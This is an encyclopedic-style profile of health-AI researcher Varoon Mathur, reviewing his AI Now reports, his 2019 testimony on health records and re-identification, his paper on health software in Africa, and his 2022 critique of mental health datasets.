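# Varoon Mathur: health data research at the AI Now Institute and work in the US government

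## Education, health activism and the fellowship at AI Now

Varoon Mathur is a software engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. He was at the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University that studied the social effects of AI, from December 2018 or earlier until at least April 2021. While there he co-wrote two of the institute's annual reports, testified to the New York City Council about electronic health records, and published a paper on what AI developers could learn from health software in Africa. In 2022 he published a study of mental health datasets. He also went to work for the US government. The institute's biography of him lists him as a Presidential Innovation Fellow (a technologist the government hires for a limited term) and an adviser to two federal agencies.

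### Machine learning and health records

A machine learning model is a program that a computer fits to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. The examples make up the training dataset, and each usually has a label, the answer the model must learn to predict. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the examples are images, and the labels might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". During training, the computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. Developers then test it on images that were not in the training dataset. The model has access only to the image and what somebody wrote down about it, so if the labels are wrong, or record something slightly different from what the developers assume, the model learns the error too.

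Much of the data in health care comes from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files in which hospitals and clinics keep a patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and billing codes. Developers want to train models on these records because hospitals hold so many of them, but nobody designed EHRs for that purpose. Mathur (2019) told the city council in *Written Testimony of Varoon Mathur* that their original purpose was billing and administration more than clinical care.

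### The University of British Columbia

Mathur took his degree at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. The Presidential Innovation Fellows' page *Varoon Mathur* and AI Now's biography give the subject as software engineering with a focus in machine learning. HLTH's *Varoon Mathur*, a 2020 speaker profile for a health technology conference, gives it as computer science with a focus in statistics. The first two biographies share whole sentences and presumably draw on the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, and the exact name of the degree remains uncertain. None of the three gives the year of the degree.

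He was also a Microsoft Data Science for Social Good fellow at UBC. According to Mitacs, a Canadian organization that supports research training, local governments have large amounts of data that could improve public services but lack people who can analyze it. The program trains data scientists by having them work on such problems. None of the biographies names Mathur's project. The UBC Data Science Institute's *Data Science Social Good 2019* describes typical projects, on electric vehicles in the city of Surrey and biodiversity data for Metro Vancouver, but he had already joined AI Now by then.

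### Universities Allied for Essential Medicines

His activism concerned drugs and patents. The HLTH profile lists him as a fellow on the coordinating committee of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), and the later biographies list him as a board member. According to Think Global Health's *Student-Led Activism Transforming the Access to Medicines Movement*, Yale law students founded UAEM in 2001, at the height of the HIV/AIDS crisis, and pressured their university.

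Universities Allied for Essential Medicines targets universities because, it says, most new drug research starts in public universities or research institutions, with public money. When a university laboratory finds a promising compound, the university can patent it and license the patent to a company, which then develops and sells the drug. An exclusive license shuts out competitors wherever the patent holds, which may include countries where hardly anyone can afford the drug. The university has its best chance to set conditions before it signs the license.

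In December 2008 UAEM released a framework for the access policies it wanted universities to adopt. That same year its members got a clause into the Democratic Party's platform in favor of letting developing countries have taxpayer-funded medicines off patent. *The Silent Epidemic of Exclusive University Licensing Policies on Compounds for Neglected Diseases and Beyond* (2010) explains that UAEM accepts patents in rich countries as a spur to innovation but asks for special license terms for low- and middle-income countries. University administrators worried that such terms would reduce drug sales and therefore their royalties. The paper argues that the two markets are separate enough for revenue to hold up. This fits UAEM's own figures, which show a tenth of the world's people, most of them in rich countries, consuming 90 percent of the drugs. A company might still fear that cheap supplies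 would be resold in rich countries.

UAEM's second request is for more research on diseases that mainly affect the poor. In *Improving Access to Medicines in Poor Countries* (2006), Chokshi, writing as a UAEM member, said that companies have been reluctant to develop drugs for these diseases because the patients cannot pay. In *Do universities have moral duties with regard to a human right to health?* (2018), the philosopher Jos Philips defended both requests by appealing to a human right to health, which in his view makes the universities' duties very weighty. UAEM says that at least 10 million people a year die for want of access to medicines. This figure is best read as an order of magnitude, since Chokshi was already quoting about 10 million, from the World Health Organization, in 2006.

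Mathur has advised on global health policy and research at the World Health Organization, according to his biographies from the Presidential Innovation Fellows and AI Now. Neither biography includes a date, a project or his role, and "advised" could mean anything from a single meeting to a long engagement. Both also list him as a former speaker at TEDx, the local conferences run under license from TED, but neither includes the talk's title or year.

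### The AI Now Institute and its annual reports

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now and were leading it in 2018, when Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) describe it as the first university research center devoted to AI's social significance. It worked on bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labor, and safety and critical infrastructure. Many of its publications were for people who make or contest decisions: a survey of court cases over government algorithms, a toolkit for advocates, and a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, which are public reviews of an automated system's likely effects before an agency commits to using it. A working group studied where datasets come from and who maintains them.

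Mathur's job title varies by source. He is a "Technology Fellow" in his 2019 testimony, a "Research Fellow" in his HLTH profile and a "Technology and Health Systems Research Fellow" in AI Now's later biography. His recorded work consists of research, writing, testimony, conference talks and comments to the press. The HLTH profile lists his interests as the design of machine learning tools for health systems and how power dynamics shape their development.

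Ten people signed the *AI Now 2018 Report*, so no passage in it can be attributed to Mathur alone. (AI Now's current citation, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), lists eleven names, with Amba Kak added.) The report discusses health care mostly as a field where companies and agencies try out systems on the public before anyone has tested them well. Its best-supported case is from Arkansas, where Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week based on a nurse's assessment. In 2016 a state assessor used a proprietary algorithm that cut her care to 32 hours, with no explanation and no chance to object. Hundreds of others also lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state and won a ruling that the program was erroneous and unconstitutional.

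The other health examples are weaker. Reporters obtained internal documents showing that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer care, had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments, but Whittaker and colleagues acknowledge that it was still in its trial phase. Two more examples are worries about what might happen. One is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had moved too fast in clearing an Apple Watch that can take an electrocardiogram, and the other is that DeepMind Health would break its promise not to share patient data once its Streams app for nurses and other health workers moved under Google.

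The report's first recommendation is to regulate AI by sector. Its signatories argue that a single national AI safety body would lack the necessary expertise, so the agencies that already oversee health, education or criminal justice should get wider powers to audit and monitor AI in their own fields. The Apple Watch case doesn't fit this argument well, because the expert agency already had the power and the complaint was about how it used that power.

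Two other passages are closely related to Mathur's later work. One rejects software said to detect mental health, among other things, from people's faces, because no robust scientific evidence supports it. The other supports "datasheets", standard documents that accompany a dataset and help users judge whether it suits their purpose.

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), published that December, had sixteen authors, again including Mathur. It describes people resisting AI systems, such as tenants who opposed facial recognition in their housing and students who protested against technology companies' military and border contracts. It contains twelve recommendations on uses of AI that widen inequality. A line highlighted in The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019) gives community groups, workers, journalists and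 researchers the main credit for restraining AI, and gives corporate ethics statements none.

Of Mathur's co-authors, Elizabeth Kaziunas matters most for his own work. A postdoctoral fellow at AI Now in 2019, she co-wrote both annual reports and later the 2022 dataset study with him and Caitlin Lustig. She studied the social construction of health data, or how institutions and companies shape what a record contains. Summarizing this research for the city council, Mathur said that records can leave out whole groups of patients because of health disparities in their communities, and that they understate chronic illnesses that patients keep quiet about because of stigma. Because these gaps are not random, collecting more records of the same sort would not fill them.

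Several other colleagues worked on how to judge automated systems. Jason Schultz, of New York University's law school, had written the impact assessment framework with Crawford, Whittaker and Dillon Reisman. Roel Dobbe argued for a wider idea of bias that includes the designers' assumptions and the setting where people use a system, as well as the data.

### Lessons from health software in Africa

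Mathur combined his two interests, global health and machine learning, in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, a short paper from May 2020. He wrote it with Saptarshi Purkayastha, an informatics researcher in Indianapolis, and Judy Wawira Gichoya, of the radiology department at Emory University. They examined the two usual justifications for medical AI and concluded that neither suits low- and middle-income countries.

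The first claim is that AI can stand in for scarce experts. They answer that Africa will have the people to fill the gaps, because its working-age population is growing and may overtake Asia's by the end of the century, while working-age populations are shrinking in more than 40 countries. This is the weakest step in the paper, because radiologists take many years and a good deal of money to train, so a young population does not ensure a supply of them.

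The second view is that AI should assist experts. The three authors accept that this can work, and cite an experiment in which 13 radiologists and a computer system read chest X-rays better together than either did alone. But this approach requires experts and money. One estimate put the cost of validating and integrating a single kidney disease application at nearly $220,000 for one US hospital system. Some vendors give hospitals their algorithms in exchange for labeled data, but in poorer countries the specialist hospitals that could make such a deal are in the big cities, where many patients can't get to them.

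Fragmented records are a further obstacle. A woman with HIV might move from the HIV clinic to the antenatal clinic when pregnant and back after the birth, while her child went to a third clinic, and the clinics could not all capture the data. Treatment rules also change. When HIV drugs were scarce, doctors kept them for the sickest patients, those with a white-blood-cell count below 200. As funding arrived, the cutoff rose to 350. A model trained on doctors' decisions in the older records would predict that a patient with a count of 300 can wait for treatment, because the records seldom show that such patients waited due to a drug shortage. Test results sent by text message are also not private where the head of the household owns the only phone, however good the encryption.

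Mathur and colleagues looked for a better model in two successful projects that did not involve AI. OpenMRS is free medical record software that began with the needs of HIV patients and spread to health facilities in 42 countries. DHIS2, which grew out of an effort to repair the health inequalities of apartheid in South Africa, gathers health data for planning and was in use in 67 countries. Both had open communities of contributors, and future users helped design them. The DHIS2 effort also trained thousands of South African health workers to develop and maintain the system. Mathur and colleagues concluded that AI work in poorer countries should focus more on information systems and the skills of health workers, and less on stand-alone programs that compete with doctors.

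The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper includes no failed project for comparison, so it cannot show that user participation was why the projects succeeded, and one of its main sources on OpenMRS is a study that Gichoya co-wrote. It does report drawbacks. Training an OpenMRS developer took close to 24 months, by which time better-paying employers were likely to be recruiting them.

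### Genomics and Covid-19, April 2021

On April 13 and 14, 2021, the National Human Genome Research Institute, the US government's center for genome research, held an online workshop on machine learning in genome science and medicine (*Machine Learning in Genomics*, 2021). The agenda, which UCSF posted, lists a 25-minute talk by Mathur, "Considerations for building ethical and socially responsible AI systems in Health Care", in the first day's session on ethical, legal and social implications. He spoke between Pamela Sankar of the University of Pennsylvania, who discussed broadening the scope of ethical questions, and Danton Char of Stanford. The AI Now Institute's *Ethical, Legal & Social Implications of machine learning in genomics* (2021) also lists the talk under his name. The day opened with a talk by Eric Topol of Scripps Research, whose work Mathur's 2020 paper drew on for its warning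 that a model's accuracy scores may not translate into better outcomes for patients.

A week later, Mathur commented on the pandemic in the AI Now Institute's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19* (2021), an article about hospitals that had turned to prediction models with a high risk of bias. He was still described as a technology fellow. He said hospitals make hard decisions all the time, but "I'm worried about algorithms being the idea of where the responsibility gets shifted."

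## The 2019 testimony on electronic health records

On November 20, 2019, Mathur testified to the New York City Council's committees on hospitals and technology about what happens when hospitals share electronic health records with technology companies. The city's hospital system was there to report progress on its new record software, as its president, Katz (2019), wrote in *Report to the Board of Directors*.

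Mathur asked the committees whether the legal definition of protected health information still works when algorithms can disclose sensitive facts without using any such information. He also asked how useful EHRs are for building algorithms that improve care. He was pessimistic about both, and said that EHRs "do not lend themselves to the development of clinical tools", despite what hospitals and cloud companies claim.

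### Google and Ascension

Mathur opened with that month's news that Google was moving the computer systems of Ascension, one of the country's largest nonprofit health systems, to its cloud and developing AI tools for Ascension's doctors and nurses. A whistleblower had revealed that the patient data going to Google still included names and other identifiers.

In *Our partnership with Ascension*, Shaukat (2019) wrote for Google that Ascension had approved a limited number of Google employees to handle identifiable records while they set up and tuned the software. The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), lets a hospital share identifiable records with a contractor without asking its patients. According to Ascension, such sharing requires a written agreement, must serve a purpose connected with care, payment or operations, and must include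 no more data than the task requires.

In its December 2019 answers to US senators, Google (2019) confirmed that patients typically cannot opt out of such sharing. It argued that opt-outs would make doctors search for records in several systems, which could endanger patients.

Accounts differ more on what Google got out of the arrangement. Healthcare Dive (2019) reported that Google was using the records to develop new products. Google told the senators that it had built its record-search tool before the Ascension pilot, and that no identifiable patient data went into the tool's models. The federal health department opened an inquiry in November 2019. In July 2021, a journalist requested the department's questions and the companies' replies (Feathers, 2021, *Project Nightingale investigation documents*). It is unclear how the inquiry ended.

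Mathur pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were also working with health data. Amazon was selling access to outside health data, and Microsoft was supplying AI to the insurer Humana and helping to run prediction tools for Epic, a maker of EHR software. Still, the Ascension case is an odd introduction to the argument that follows, because Mathur's technical examples all concern data without names. Google already had the patients' names legally, so nobody needed to work out who the patients were.

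### HIPAA and re-identification

Mathur described protected health information as data that ties directly and uniquely to a person, such as a name, a birth date or an email address. The legal definition is wider and, according to the federal health department (HHS), covers information about a person's health, care or payment for care if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. It therefore includes a diagnosis in a named patient's file but not a name in a phone book.

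The privacy rule does not restrict what anyone does with records that a hospital has de-identified, which it can do in two ways. The hospital can delete eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs and any date more exact than a year, as long as it does not know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains, and Mathur argued that new computational methods made it serious.

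His first example was a way to connect two de-identified records of the same patient. *Probabilistic record linkage of de-identified research datasets with discrepancies using diagnosis codes* (Hejblum, Weber and colleagues, 2019) treats each patient as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for every diagnosis code. Its algorithm estimates the probability that two lists belong to the same person. A shared diagnosis usually counts for much more than one absent from both lists, because most patients lack most diagnoses. The algorithm also allows for some disagreement between the lists, since a clinic may have recorded something that a hospital did not.

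They tried it on two research datasets of arthritis patients from one Boston hospital network, with 26,681 and 6,394 people. They identified 3,831 probable matches between the datasets by looking for patients with identical laboratory results on identical dates. They then removed the laboratory data and ran the algorithm on the diagnosis codes alone. It found more than 80 percent of the matches, and more than 80 percent of the pairs it proposed were correct. With an older method, at most 26 percent of the proposed pairs were correct.

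This supports Mathur less than it may seem to. The two datasets came from the same hospitals and covered overlapping years. Hejblum and colleagues expected their method to fail on most de-identified datasets, which have too little information in common. Linking two nameless records doesn't identify anyone, although the combined history gives someone with bad intentions more to match against other sources.

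The second, more direct example was a 2019 study by Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head captures the shape of the face as well as the brain. The researchers recruited 84 volunteers who had recently had such a scan, and photographed each from five angles. They reconstructed the volunteers' faces from the scans and used Microsoft's face recognition software to match the photographs to the reconstructions. The software's top match was correct for 70 people, or 83 percent, whereas guessing would have produced about one correct match.

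The software had only 84 faces to choose from, and the right one was always among them. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that searching the world's population for the owner of one anonymous scan is much harder. But Schwarz and colleagues tested roughly the situation of someone who has a photograph of a person and suspects that the person took part in a particular study.

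Later research supports this example. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues report in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025) that Microsoft's product was up to 98 percent accurate. Microsoft has since restricted access to it, so they tested free software on 182 people and still matched almost 60 percent. It is also uncertain whether HIPAA's ban on full-face photographs "and any comparable images" covers brain scans. If it doesn't, a hospital could remove every identifier HIPAA lists and release a scan with the face still in it.

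Mathur's last example was a lawsuit against Google and the University of Chicago. The university had given Google the de-identified EHRs of every adult it treated from January 2010 through June 2016, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Google and the university were training models to predict hospital readmissions and other medical events. The records kept their dates, which are among the eighteen identifiers on the list, but Google had agreed not to identify anyone, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage (2023). Matt Dinerstein, a patient at the university in June 2015, argued that Google could combine those dates with location data from his phone. Mathur quoted the complaint's claim that Google was "uniquely able" to identify almost all the patients.

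The district court dismissed Dinerstein's case in 2020, and on July 11, 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing because he had not shown the actual or imminent harm that a federal lawsuit requires. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) reports that the judges considered re-identification a hypothetical risk and described the data transfer as "an event that caused him no harm". They did not have to decide how easily Google could have identified him. The ruling does not support the idea that Google was exposing patients, but it fits Mathur's broader worry about gaps in the law, since a patient in Dinerstein's position cannot sue in federal court until harm has occurred or is imminent.

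### Records as training data

Mathur also argued that patients who give up privacy get less in return than hospitals suppose. He repeated the point about billing and cited a Michigan State University study that found EHRs record what matters to political and corporate interests, and not necessarily what matters to patients. He also cited his colleague Kaziunas's research on the people whom records leave out. He concluded that models trained on EHRs were likely to be "highly biased".

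Mathur's best evidence was a paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, published less than four weeks before his testimony. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management", a program that provides extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically flagged patients for enrollment if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

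The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which served as a proxy for need. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Because of this gap in costs, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

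Whether an audit would catch this depends on the outcome it checks. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same risk score had similar costs, but the Black patients were much sicker. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. To estimate how this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the problem.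 Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
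|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

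Mathur took the study as proof that patient data leave out the circumstances of people's lives. It is a poor example for his stronger claim that EHRs are unsuited to clinical tools, because the faulty algorithm ran on insurance claims, and the researchers used diagnoses and test results from EHRs to show what was wrong with it. The repair kept the same patients and inputs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise attributes the fault to the choice of cost as a proxy, not to the model. Checking for such errors may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible labels using the claims of 1,024 patients.

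Mathur could reply that a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so someone who rarely sees a doctor looks healthy in the record. If that happens more often to Black patients, the real gap was wider than 26.3 percent and the repaired algorithm still reflects some of it. This is a good reason to distrust any label until it has been checked against outside evidence, but it falls well short of showing that EHRs are useless for clinical tools, and his claim as worded was too strong. The study also concerns a fairly simple risk score from the 2010s, so it cannot show how well newer models trained on full records perform.

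### The three recommendations

The first of Mathur's three requests to the council was to make health systems carry out an algorithmic impact assessment whenever they buy AI along with cloud services. AI Now had designed these assessments for public agencies, and Mathur wanted hospitals to use them to notify patients and get their consent before training models on their records. This would go well beyond what HIPAA requires. A hospital could keep a patient's file in its usual system and still leave it out of a training dataset, so Google's safety objection to opt-outs is not really an argument against the proposal.

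However, asking patients for consent is in tension with his own argument about data. The patients who trust hospitals least would presumably refuse most often, so the training datasets would represent them even less well.

His second request was that health systems state publicly whether they combine social media data with EHRs to monitor patients. He argued that health predictions from social media are often inaccurate and biased, but the source he cited was a news article about software that detects hate speech, which is a different task. His other reason, that such monitoring usually happens without patients' consent, is a stronger argument for disclosure.

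The third recommendation was a citywide evaluation of disparate impact, which would check whether a system leaves some groups worse off even if it does not explicitly use race or income. The Obermeyer study directly supports this recommendation, but it also shows that the city would have to specify which outcome to check, which the recommendation did not do. An evaluator who compared the algorithm's scores with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong. It is unclear whether the city acted on any of the three recommendations.

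### Hospital models during Covid-19

The pandemic soon put hospitals under pressure to use the sort of tools Mathur had warned about. His April 2021 remark on shifting responsibility comes from *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter, 2021), an investigation for MedCity News. Reuter contacted 80 hospitals, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Because most hospitals did not reply, these figures are weak evidence of how common the tools were. MIT Technology Review (2021) ran into the same difficulty and reported that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold them AI.

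Reuter's accounts of individual hospitals are more informative. Michigan Medicine expected three times as many patients as it had beds, and considered using a risk score from Epic to decide whom to send to a field hospital. It tested the score on more than 300 Covid-19 patients and found a threshold below which 90 percent of patients would not need intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee on such tools, did not think that was good enough to base a decision on. The expected overflow never came. More than 100 hospitals were using the same score. Stanford built its own model and tested it on past data from 159 patients, too few to compare racial groups, then shelved it as cases fell. Duke used no such models, partly because conditions changed so quickly that a model suited to one month might not suit the next.

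Reuter also cites a review of more than 200 Covid-19 prediction models, most of which had a high risk of bias. BMJ's *Flawed models of prognosis being proposed for medical decision-making, say researchers* covers the first few months of this work and gives some of the reasons. For example, some researchers left out patients who were still ill when the study ended, so their models were trained only on patients who had already recovered or died.

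The Food and Drug Administration had cleared none of the models that the surveyed hospitals built themselves, and at the time it did not require clearance for most software that advises clinicians. Most of the hospitals did not tell patients when a model influenced their care. Mathur called the situation the "wild, wild west". He also told Reuter that the race and ethnicity data in EHRs were not clean enough to build into a model, because people do not always describe themselves in ways that fit the form.

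His remark about responsibility was part of a longer complaint. He accepted that hospitals would have to make hard choices, but said they did not name the constraints that forced those choices. Reuter's article includes an example. When Stanford Medicine rationed its first Covid-19 vaccines, its system ranked administrators and doctors who worked remotely ahead of most of its 1,300 residents, the trainee doctors who had been treating patients in person. After an uproar, the university blamed a "complex algorithm", but the system used only rules that people had written, with no machine learning.

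## The study of mental health datasets

In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) examined three datasets, made from British school essays, Reddit posts and tweets, that are used to train programs to detect mental illness. They argued that the datasets' makers had left out much of what matters to people who live with mental illness, and that programs trained on such data could harm those people.

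Psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients say and how they say it. Some computer scientists hope a program could detect the same clues, such as frequent changes of topic or an unusual use of pronouns, in everyday writing. They distinguish explicit signals, such as a statement that the writer has a diagnosis, from implicit ones, which the writer may not notice. Social media appeals to them because people post between appointments, when no clinician is observing them, a period some researchers call the "clinical whitespace".

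### How the study worked

Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas used situational analysis, a sociological method in which researchers collect documents about a subject and draw maps of the people, organizations, technologies and ideas involved. Lustig and Kaziunas began with scientific papers and news articles on AI in behavioral health, the US term for mental health and related conditions. Mathur led the second stage, on the datasets.

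Each author separately did a "close reading" of all three datasets, and then they compared notes. They looked at how the makers had formatted the data, where each entry came from and what it had meant to the people who recorded it. They also read the accompanying instructions, websites, ethics applications and research papers. The analysis took a year.

All three datasets came from one research community, which Mathur and colleagues call "the Workshop". They used pseudonyms because they wanted to criticize common practices rather than particular people. Readers can still identify the workshop, because the references include its organizers' papers from the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych).

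CLPsych holds a contest every year. The organizers release a dataset with some of the labels withheld, and teams compete to predict them. Afterwards the dataset often becomes a benchmark that other researchers use to compare their models, so a flaw in it can affect work for years. The teams consisted mainly of computer and data scientists, and Mathur and colleagues saw no sign that patients took part.

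### The school essays

The oldest material comes from the National Child Development Study, which has followed everyone born in Great Britain during one week of March 1958. In 1969, when the children were 11, they had 30 minutes to imagine their lives at 25. (Mathur and colleagues' summary tables date this material to the 1950s, an unfortunate slip in a paper about neglected history.)

*CLPsych 2018 Shared Task* (Lynn, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest that used more than 10,000 of these essays. The labels for age 11 came from teachers, who filled in a behavior checklist called the Bristol Social Adjustment Guide. One item was "miserable, depressed, seldom smiles", and a higher total meant more signs of trouble. The labels for adulthood came from a distress questionnaire that the children later answered at 23, 33, 42 and 50. Teams had to predict both sets of labels from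 the essay, the child's gender and the father's social class.

Mathur and colleagues compare two of the children. One wanted to be a draftsman, live near a river to go fishing, and later join the navy. The other wanted to become a hospital matron, and liked sewing, cowboy films and keeping fish. Both fathers had skilled manual jobs. The first child scored 4 on the teachers' checklist and the second scored 57, and nothing in the essays obviously explains the gap. The average in the contest's test data was about 8, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so a score of 57 is very unusual, at almost six standard deviations above the average.

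Mathur and colleagues suspect that the scores partly reflected how teachers saw poor children. The teachers had no specialized training, and they might have mistaken a poor child's manners or way of speaking for a behavior problem. The dataset then included the resulting score as a measure of the child's psychological health. A model trained on such scores would learn which words and spellings go with high scores, including some that are signs of poverty. It could then label a new child as troubled for writing the way poor children do, using poverty as a proxy for being troubled much as the algorithm in the Obermeyer study used cost as a proxy for need.

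The two children do not demonstrate this, however, because their fathers belonged to the same class. Class as the dataset records it therefore cannot explain why one scored 4 and the other 57. Mathur and colleagues point out that the father's job is a crude measure that leaves out the mother's earnings, the family's ethnicity and the size of the household, but they do not know whether the two families differed in any of these ways.

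The contest results provide a better test. Lynn and colleagues measured how closely predictions followed the real scores, using a correlation *r* that they adjusted for measurement error:

r(adjusted) = r / √(0.77 × 0.70)

The adjustment raises every correlation by about 36 percent. The table gives the adjusted figures, where 0 means no relationship.

| Information used for the prediction | Teacher's score at 11 | Distress at 23, 33 and 42 (average) |
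|---|---|---|
| Father's social class | 0.195 | 0.088 |
| Gender | 0.220 | 0.282 |
| Gender and class | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Words in the essay | 0.493 | 0.295 |
| Best contest entry | 0.579 | 0.319 |

Without the adjustment, the correlation between predictions from class and the teachers' scores was about 0.14, so class accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation, and the scores were not mainly a record of the father's job. An essay might still reveal more about a child's circumstances than a job title does, so the proxy remains possible. Mathur and colleagues could have looked for it by comparing the adult distress of poor and better-off children with the same teacher score. Less distress among the poor children would suggest that teachers had marked them too harshly.

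The last column casts more doubt on the contest, because essays added almost nothing to gender and class in predicting adult distress. A simple model using the teachers' scores, gender and class scored 0.348, better than any entry. Lynn and colleagues still considered the results evidence for the strength of language-based assessment, which they thought might be most valuable where detailed assessments are costly or burdensome.

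Mathur and colleagues objected that this would bring a model that might be biased against poor children into the places where they live. Their worry is reasonable, but Lynn and colleagues wanted to improve the model's accuracy first, then run small trials in which only trained professionals saw the predictions, and eventually run a randomized trial.

### Reddit posts and suicide risk

The second dataset concerns a Reddit forum where people discuss suicidal thoughts. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* page, it covers 11,129 people who had posted there and an equal number who had not. The task was to rate a person's suicide risk on a four-point scale from none to severe.

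Experts rated only a small part of the data, 245 of the forum's users, although Mathur and colleagues write that experts assigned the ratings. Another 621 ratings came from crowdsourcing, in which many people online each do a little of the work. The 2019 contest used only the crowdsourced ratings. The University of Maryland recommends the expert ratings for final tests because the experts agreed well with one another.

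The dataset's makers chose a scale over a yes-or-no label because mental health services have too few specialists and must decide whom to see first. But Mathur and colleagues found that many people in the dataset already knew they were depressed or suicidal and had asked for help. These people wrote about treatments that had failed, therapy they could not afford and clinicians they did not trust. Mathur and colleagues ask what a warning would do for someone who has spent months looking for a psychiatrist who accepts their insurance.

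People on this forum naturally knew about their condition, since that was why they went there. A detection program would presumably help most those who have told nobody. Mathur and colleagues make a related but stronger objection about the Twitter data, that a model trained on people who disclose their illness may not work on people who do not.

### Tweets about depression and PTSD

The Twitter dataset comes from a 2015 contest on depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015), in *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, searched for users who had publicly stated a diagnosis. A person checked each statement to exclude jokes and quotations, and the organizers deleted the tweet that contained it so that models could not rely on it. They then collected up to 3,000 of each user's latest tweets. The 600 users whom Mathur and colleagues mention are the test set: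 150 with depression, 150 with PTSD and 300 others for comparison. The training set had another 1,146. Teams had to distinguish each condition from the comparison group and from the other condition.

Age and gender affect both a person's risk of mental illness and the way they write. To keep them from distorting the results, the organizers paired each user with a diagnosis with a comparison user of the same gender and similar age. Twitter did not supply age or gender, so the organizers used software that guessed both from the tweets. Mathur and colleagues found a man who wrote about serving in Vietnam but whose age the software had estimated at about 34. His comparison user may well have been decades younger than he was. A model could then seem to detect PTSD when it was partly detecting age. Mathur and colleagues give only this example, so it is unclear how often such errors occurred.

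They also criticize the choice of users. Most had tweeted far more than 1,000 times, but some people with mental illnesses read about their condition online and rarely post. A few accounts looked automated, though the way Twitter used to record retweets may explain this. Language also varies between communities on Twitter. One team had linked frequent swearing to depression, but swearing is normal in some groups and rare in others.

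Coppersmith and colleagues also acknowledged that they had made the groups equal in size, whereas most people on Twitter have neither condition. They therefore expected false alarms to be 7 to 15 times as frequent in real use. Suppose a program finds 80 of 100 users with PTSD and wrongly flags 10 of 100 others. Of the 90 people it flags, 89 percent have PTSD. With 1,000 others and the same error rates, it would wrongly flag 100 people, and only 44 percent of those flagged would have PTSD.

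### What "disordering datasets" means

Mathur and colleagues call the problems in all three datasets sociotechnical misalignments, meaning mismatches between how people build or use a dataset and the lives of those it describes. The datasets of essays and tweets left out the historical setting of the essays and the social setting of the tweets. The makers of the Reddit dataset were trying to identify people in need, but many of those people had already asked for care and failed to get it.

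The paper's title plays on two meanings of "disorder". Psychiatrists use the word for mental illnesses, a usage that patient groups and disability activists have long criticized, and as a verb it means to throw something into confusion. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied early medical AI, had written that its builders "deleted the social" from their picture of the work. Mathur and colleagues go further and say that datasets "actively disorder the social experience of illness", because they represent it as signals and diagnostic categories. They also use "disordering datasets" as a name for research that shifts attention from the patients to the people who build the datasets and the assumptions they make.

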